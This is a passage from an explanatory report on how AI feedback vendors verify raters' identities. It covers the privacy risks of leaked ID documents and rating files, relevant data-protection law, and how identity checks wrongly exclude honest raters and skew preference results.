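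Teiss reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor in April and later ended it. Mercor says the effect on its clients' data was limited because many clients have raters work on the clients' own platforms. Clients can also move to another vendor, but raters who leave can't take back their passport images.

### Documents taken from product users

Product users run the same risk when a company asks them for ID. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach of a customer service contractor's systems might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have many more, which Discord denied. OpenAI's age check for adults whom its software mistakes for minors serves much the same purpose, so ID images could accumulate there too unless they are deleted promptly.

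Companies that specialise in ID checks are attractive targets because they serve many clients. Muncaster (2026), in *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*, reports that several victims of a recent leak of driving licence data are suing IDScan, the company they believe is responsible.

### A name next to a judgement

A leaked ID can cost a rater money. If the leaked file also holds their ratings, it can reveal what they think, since raters may compare answers about abortion, religion, sex or war. Some raters also write the hateful or violent prompts that developers use to test a model's safety. A leaked file could show such a prompt next to the rater's legal name, without the instructions to write it.

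Many comparisons together can reveal a lot about a rater, even if each one reveals very little. Suppose people on the political left choose the left-leaning answer in a pair 60% of the time, and people on the right choose it 40% of the time. A rater on the left who judges ten such pairs will typically choose the left-leaning answer six times. If both sides were equally likely at the start, the rater is now 1.5^(6 − 4), or 2.25, times as likely to be on the left as on the right. After a hundred pairs with the same split, the ratio is 1.5^(60 − 40), or about 3,300.

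Real ratings would give weaker evidence of a rater's own views, since raters often have to follow the client's guidelines. A hostile employer or government might ignore that distinction. A rater in a country that punishes homosexuality could be in danger for repeatedly preferring answers that defend gay rights, even if the guidelines required it.

The client may be able to connect raters' names to their ratings without any data breach. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allowed the company to give clients personal information to show that it had confirmed a rater's identity, and to share the rater's work. Under Scale AI's current policy, which is more explicit, clients may receive a rater's name, location, education and experience, as well as what the rater submitted. Because Outlier hides its clients behind code names, a client may know a rater's identity without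 the rater knowing whose model they are judging.

If the plaintiffs in the Mercor lawsuits are right that monitoring software captured contractors' screens, some of the screenshots probably show the answers a contractor was judging and could also link those answers to the contractor's name.

### Whether people answer differently once a site knows them

People who know about this risk may change their answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that a login could shift the mix of votes on Arena, because people may behave differently once they no longer feel anonymous, but it doesn't measure this effect. Survey researchers have long found that people admit to more drug use and other embarrassing behaviour on a private form than to an interviewer. But an interviewer is present, whereas a login only leaves a record, so the effect on votes could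 be much smaller.

Even a small effect could matter on a divided question. Suppose ten raters would privately split six to four in favour of answer A, but one of the six votes for B for fear of being seen to prefer A. The count becomes five to five, and A's Bradley-Terry lead of 0.41 disappears. If everyone fears the same disapproval, the error always goes in the same direction, so collecting more votes won't remove it.

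Arena could test this by randomly requiring some visitors to log in before voting and letting others vote anonymously. It would need to count the people who leave at the login page and compare the votes of those who stay. If people with unpopular views leave more often, the ranking would change even if all the remaining voters answered honestly.

### What the law limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A passport photograph becomes biometric data in this sense when face-matching software measures it for identification. The company then needs an exception to the general ban on using such data, most often the person's explicit and freely given consent. It must also collect only the data it needs and keep that data no longer than necessary.

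Scale AI's policy cites a legitimate interest in reducing fraud as its legal basis for checking identity. Under the GDPR, that can justify using ordinary personal data, but biometric identification also needs one of the special exceptions. Scale AI may ask for consent separately during the check, but that consent may not be freely given if the rater needs the work. World's payments for scans raise the same concern. A real alternative, such as a video call with staff, would make it easier to refuse. Scale AI says raters may have another way to verify their identity "under certain circumstances".

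The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or sex life. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A file of ratings under a legal name could therefore need this protection even if the vendor never asked about the rater's views.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strongest biometric laws in the United States, requires a company to explain in writing why it is scanning someone's face and how long it will keep the data, and to obtain written consent. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Entrust, which owns the company that checks IDs for Prolific, published its *Biometric Data Policy* (2024)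 partly to meet the law's requirement for a public retention schedule. Entrust expects its customers to inform users and get their consent.

Under the Illinois law, people can sue a company for $1,000 if it broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. A vendor that negligently scanned 10,000 Illinois raters without proper consent could owe $10 million. The law covers the measurements of a rater's face but not the picture of their driving licence, because it excludes ordinary photographs.

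A separate Illinois law covers employers that use AI to analyse video interviews. They must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get consent, and they must delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Mercor uses AI interviews, but the law is written for employers filling jobs based in Illinois, so it may not protect an independent contractor who rates answers from home.

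### Deletion, outside verifiers and separate files

The simplest remedy is to delete the documents after the check. Britain's government login service deletes its selfie biometrics after 30 days, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*. A vendor that checks 1,000 new people a day would hold about 30,000 people's data at any time under a 30-day limit, compared with at least 730,000 under a two-year limit. Even if the vendor deletes documents immediately, an intruder who stays for a week, as Mercor's may have done, could copy the documents of 7,000 people as they arrive. Images can also remain in backups or be kept for appeals after the main copy is deleted.

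Full deletion would also let people enrol again unnoticed, as it would with World's iris codes. ID.me (2022), a US verification company, said it used faceprints partly to stop people from fraudulently creating several accounts. It couldn't do that if it deleted all the faceprints. A vendor could delete the images and keep only names and birth dates, but it couldn't detect a forged identity from these.

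An outside verifier can keep the documents away from the vendor. Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a service called Relay, which checks a claim about a person, such as their age or that they are real, and sends the business a result such as "pass" or "fail". Persona then deletes all the personal data. The vendor has no passport image to lose, but an intruder at Persona could still see documents during the check.

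Outlier raters don't get Relay's privacy protection just because Persona runs their check. Scale AI describes Persona as a service provider, and when Persona works in that role, the client's privacy terms apply. Persona's other services also keep more data than Relay does. A pass from Relay doesn't limit anyone to one account, because Persona keeps nothing that would reveal a second visit. The verifier could add a nullifier for each vendor, as personhood credentials do, but a vendor that pays raters would still need their bank details.

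Separating identity from ratings addresses the harm that is particular to feedback. The vendor stores ratings under a random code and keeps the list that links codes to names on another system, so someone who steals only the ratings gets no names. The two systems need separate logins because someone who steals both the ratings and the list can link them, and the malware in LiteLLM was designed to harvest credentials. The vendor should also give the client the code instead of the rater's name, and use a new code for each project so that the client can't build a long profile of the rater.

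A code won't hide every rater's identity. If only one Norwegian cardiologist worked on a project, the client can probably guess who it was, and writing style can identify people from their written explanations. The vendor could destroy the link between code and name once it has paid the rater and settled any disputes. But if it later discovers that the account belonged to an attacker, it can no longer find and remove that person's ratings. For comparisons about politics, religion or sex, it may be worth destroying the link early and accepting that some false ratings will stay in the data.

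## Which honest raters the checks turn away

Identity checks turn away some honest people because they lack the phone number or passport that a vendor asks for, or because software rejects their genuine passport. If these people judge answers differently from the raters who pass, excluding them changes what a model learns, much as a batch of false accounts would.

### People without an ID, a phone or a bank account

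The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* estimates that more than 800 million people lack official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Over half are children whose births were never registered, which leaves at most about 400 million adults. In Sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In Niger the gap between men and women is 20 percentage points.

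According to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a survey of nearly 150,000 adults, 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, though nearly 900 million of them own a phone, including 530 million with a smartphone. Some of these adults could rate answers but couldn't receive the pay unless a relative accepted it for them.

Many people use a SIM card registered in someone else's name. LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary of the same survey by a Luxembourg fintech centre, puts the share at 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries. eKantipur's *More than 40 percent do not have a SIM card in their* (2025) lists Nepal, Jordan, Morocco and Tanzania among the countries where the share exceeds 40%. The usual reasons are innocent. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *World Bank claims 23% mobile phones have SIM cards with wrong identities* mentions second-hand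 phones and relatives who travel to a city and buy cards for the whole family.

People whose SIM card is registered in someone else's name can still receive a code by text, so an ordinary phone check doesn't exclude them. They fail only if the vendor compares their name with the carrier's records. The World Bank reports that digital work platforms in many countries require a SIM card in the user's own name. About 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so a phone check often doesn't help someone who has failed an ID check.

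All these figures describe whole populations. A rater also needs an internet connection and often good English. People who have both are more likely to have an ID, so vendors probably refuse a smaller share of their applicants.

A refugee with a valid passport may still fail Prolific's check, because Prolific generally asks for an ID from the country where the participant lives, which a recent arrival may not have. Enrolling at an Orb requires no documents, but the applicant has to travel to one. For a rater who earns $15 an hour, a journey of six hours each way costs $180 in lost work, plus the fare. Someone whose eyes are too damaged for a usable scan can't enrol at all, and the system would reject a few more people whose irises happened to match a stranger's.

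### Genuine documents that the software refuses

The best evidence on which groups ID software wrongly refuses comes from a study that the US General Services Administration (GSA) ran with academic researchers. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people across the United States. Participants used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers counted every refusal of an honest person, whether the fault lay in the photo, the document check, the face match or the liveness check. They gave the products animal names to hide the suppliers.

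| Product | Honest people refused | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

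These rates are much higher than those of the best systems in the DHS trial, which tested each step separately. Here a person had to pass every step, with whatever phone and lighting they had at home.

The researchers call a product equitable if its refusal rate for every group falls within the margin around its average. This is a weak guarantee, because Marmot could refuse one group 7% of the time and another 14% and still qualify. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group, so a larger study might have found more differences. The true refusal rates may also be higher, because the results leave out people who gave up partway through.

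Biometric Update reports that Jay Meier of FaceTec, a face-recognition company, objected to GSA testing firms that combine other companies' software instead of the companies, such as FaceTec, that make it. His objection matters for judging how good face matching can be, but rater vendors tend to buy a combined service, as Mercor does from Persona.

### Worn fingerprints in India

Although the rater vendors compared earlier don't ask for fingerprints, India's Aadhaar system is useful evidence of what happens when a large, mostly poor population has to pass a biometric check repeatedly. Many households have to match a fingerprint to collect subsidised food.

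Estimates of how often Aadhaar authentication fails range from 2.5% to 12%. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* counts ration cards over about two weeks in one state. In *State of Aadhaar*, Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues (2019) asked people across India about their last attempt to collect food. UIDAI, which runs Aadhaar, has published match rates for all uses, and in 2018 it gave India's Supreme Court a separate figure for government services, according to Biometric Update.

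| Source | What it counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI, 2014 | Biometric checks of all kinds | 5% |
| Andhra Pradesh, December 2017 | Ration cards | 2.5% |
| UIDAI, 2018 | Checks for government services | 12% |
| Totapally and colleagues, 2019 | People collecting rations | 4.7% |

UIDAI's 12% figure understates how often attempts fail, because the agency counts a check as successful if a later attempt on the same day works. But some of the failures it counts may be impostors whom the system was right to refuse. A 2012 trial put fingerprint accuracy at 98%, so Aadhaar, like the selfie software, did worse in daily use than in a test.

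Indian law says that nobody should lose a service because they can't pass the check. In the 2019 survey, 4.7% of ration users failed it. About two thirds of them got their food anyway, so the law and the fallbacks clearly prevented a lot of harm, but the rest, 1.5% of ration users, went home with nothing.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025) attributes many fingerprint failures to old age and manual labour. Enrolment misses some groups too. About 95% of adults had Aadhaar in 2019, but 30% of homeless people didn't.

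Correcting a bad record costs money. India's state auditor, the CAG, found that people paid for about 22 million biometric updates in a single year, although the poor quality of the original scans wasn't their fault. It also found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why checks fail. A vendor that records only "failed" for each refused rater would likewise be unable to distinguish people with forged documents from honest people whose documents are damaged.

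### Barred countries and shared computers

Some honest people could pass every check but live in a country where the vendor doesn't recruit. Outlier advertises work in 52 countries, so people in well over a hundred others may be unable to join. Sanctions explain a few of these exclusions, and a lack of demand for the local language probably explains many more.

Vendors can also leave a country after people have come to depend on the work. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP report by Rojas, Kenyan workers say that Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform, cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. The company told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it closed the accounts because the workers had broken its rules. It also said it had paid for every completed task. The report doesn't establish who is right. The Data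 Labelers Association, a Kenyan group with 800 members, was considering legal action.

Honest people can also look suspicious because they share equipment. During Venezuela's economic crisis, parents and children took turns on one computer to label data for AI companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). Many worked on laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren and that families had since resold several times. A vendor that links accounts by device would connect everyone in the household, and perhaps a previous owner of the laptop.

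A refugee without papers might work through a relative's account. The rules forbid this with good reason, because a vendor can't easily distinguish it from commercial account renting. But sharing an account can have the opposite effect on the data from creating an extra identity. If a mother and son share one account, the developer counts them as one rater and may conclude that this rater is inconsistent.

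### Closed accounts and unpaid work

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, worked for the vendor Appen. She told MIT Technology Review that she received an email accusing her of giving "dishonest answers" on a task. Customer service agreed that this was an administrative error, but Appen restored her account only after months of messages, which she wrote with Google Translate. Suspended Appen workers also lose access to any earnings they haven't withdrawn. The minimum withdrawal was $10, and in a bad week Fuentes made $6 to $8.

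Appen replied that it received thousands of requests a day, answered them by priority and was trying to respond faster. It also said more workers were using VPNs to appear to be in countries with higher pay.

In July 2026 an Outlier worker started a petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* (2026). The worker claims that Outlier closed their account overnight, gave no reason and kept $170, and that the same has happened to hundreds of others, with no way to appeal. The petition collected 1,000 signatures within hours. It includes no documents and no reply from the company, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer lost money. When MIT Technology Review put similar complaints about Remotasks to Scale AI in 2022, the company said it investigates all of them and may remove people for fraud, spam or consistently poor work.

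Outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts that vendors close belong to honest people, but a purge of ration cards in India suggests that the share can be very high. Between 2016 and 2018, the state of Jharkhand cancelled cards that it believed belonged to people who didn't exist. According to The Wire, a sample survey by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. The figure doesn't carry over to rater accounts, which attract far more professional fraud, but it is a reason not to count every closed account as a fraud prevented. Tech Policy Press notes that economists make the same complaint about Aadhaar in general, because a fall in the number of recipients can mean fewer fakes or fewer real people.

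The right to appeal depends mostly on the vendor. OneForma allows three attempts at its ID check and has staff review each case. A 2024 European Union directive on platform work goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to close a worker's account and giving the worker written reasons and a review. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Its definition of platform work includes work done online, but Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass it, complained to AFP that it doesn't mention click workers. The directive also won't help raters outside the EU, such as those in Nairobi.

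A vendor could remove much of the harm if it stopped sending tasks to an account it suspects but still paid for finished work that passed its quality review. If it later proves fraud, it will have spent a few days' pay on that account. At the moment, a vendor that closes an account by mistake may save money, so it has little reason to look for its mistakes.

### How refusals change a result

Suppose 80% of honest raters belong to a group in which 47% prefer answer X to answer Y, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 65% prefer X. Among 1,000 raters, X gets 376 votes from the larger group and 130 from the smaller one, and wins with 50.6%.

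Now the vendor adds a check that refuses 5% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. This leaves 760 and 120 raters. The share for X becomes

(760 × 0.47 + 120 × 0.65) / 880 = 49.5%

and Y wins, although nobody has cheated. To do the same damage without the check, an attacker would have to add about 23 false votes for Y to the original 1,000, because 506 out of 1,023 is also 49.5%. If the check's only purpose is to protect this result, it does more harm than good unless it keeps out at least that many false votes.

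Two ordinary problems can together produce a refusal rate of about 40%, for example if 30% of a country's adults have no ID and the software refuses 15% of those who do. Biased software alone would usually have a smaller effect. If a product with Dingo's average refused 22% of the smaller group and about 14% of the larger, X would still win with 50.3%.

Recruiting more raters dilutes the votes of an attacker with 23 accounts, but it doesn't reduce the bias from exclusion. With 100,000 raters, the same refusal rates would again leave X at 49.5%, and an attacker would need about 2,300 false votes to have the same effect. Exclusion is harmless only where the groups agree, so a vendor could reasonably worry less about it on arithmetic questions than on questions about religion or family life.

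### Letting honest people back in

The obvious remedy is to offer more than one way to pass. Government Executive (2024) reports that the US government's Login.gov lets people prove their identity remotely or in person. A second route helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, an in-person check helps someone with a poor camera, but it doesn't help someone without ID if both routes require it.

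Attackers will use whichever route is cheaper, so if a vendor accepts a phone code from anyone who says they have no passport, each extra account again costs an attacker about $0.26. The vendor could limit accounts opened with a phone code to a few tasks a week until they build up a record, but honest people without passports would then earn less.

Human review of refused applicants is cheap. Marmot would refuse 105 of 1,000 honest applicants. If each review costs $5, reviewing all of them adds about 53 cents per applicant. In the example above, a review that let back in half of the refused people in each group would put X ahead again by about one vote. But reviewers also have to deal with the attackers the software refused. If 100 attackers apply alongside the 1,000 honest people and the software stops 90 of them, nearly half the cases under review are fraudulent. A reviewer who believes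 every story would let the attackers back in, and one who is short of time may just confirm the software's decisions.

Vouching can help someone who has no documents but has friends or colleagues among the raters. But it also makes extra accounts cheaper. If each verified rater can vouch for one newcomer, an attacker who pays $70 for an account gets a second one free, so the accounts cost $35 each on average, and less if newcomers can vouch too. Ford objects that participation shouldn't depend on social connections, and a refugee who has just arrived may know nobody who is already verified. Vouching therefore suits a vendor that recruits through local organisations better than one whose raters never meet.

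A developer can also leave the check alone and reweight the data afterwards, giving each remaining rater more weight if their group lost a larger share of its members. In the example, 95% of the larger group passed, so each of its raters counts as 1/0.95, or 1.05 votes. Only 60% of the smaller group passed, so each of its raters counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 votes. This brings the groups back to 800 and 200 votes, and X wins with 50.6%.

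Reweighting works only if the people who passed think like the people in their group who didn't. Suppose 80% of those refused in the smaller group would have chosen X, compared with 55% of those who passed. The group's overall figure is still 65%, but the developer sees only the 55%. After reweighting, X gets 48.6% and loses. This could easily happen if the check mostly refuses the poorest members of a group and they have different views from the rest.

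Reweighting is also unreliable when too few people from a group remain, and impossible when none do. If the check refuses 95% of a smaller group of 200, each of the ten remaining raters has to count as 20 votes. A couple of careless raters could then decide a close comparison. An attacker who gets one account into the group would have about 18 votes, since 11 accounts would now share the group's 200. Heavy reweighting therefore makes the accounts of under-represented people more valuable to fake.

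The developer needs to know which group each rater belongs to and how large each group should be. A rater's country is easy to find out because the vendor already records it. Income, disability and skin tone are harder to find out, and asking about them adds sensitive facts to files that intruders already want.

A vendor could test whether refused people judge differently from accepted raters by paying some of them to judge a small set of comparisons that is kept out of the training data. If their answers match those of accepted raters from the same group, reweighting is probably safe for similar questions. The sample would include some attackers, but anyone trying to steer the model would have little to gain from lying, since the answers wouldn't affect it.
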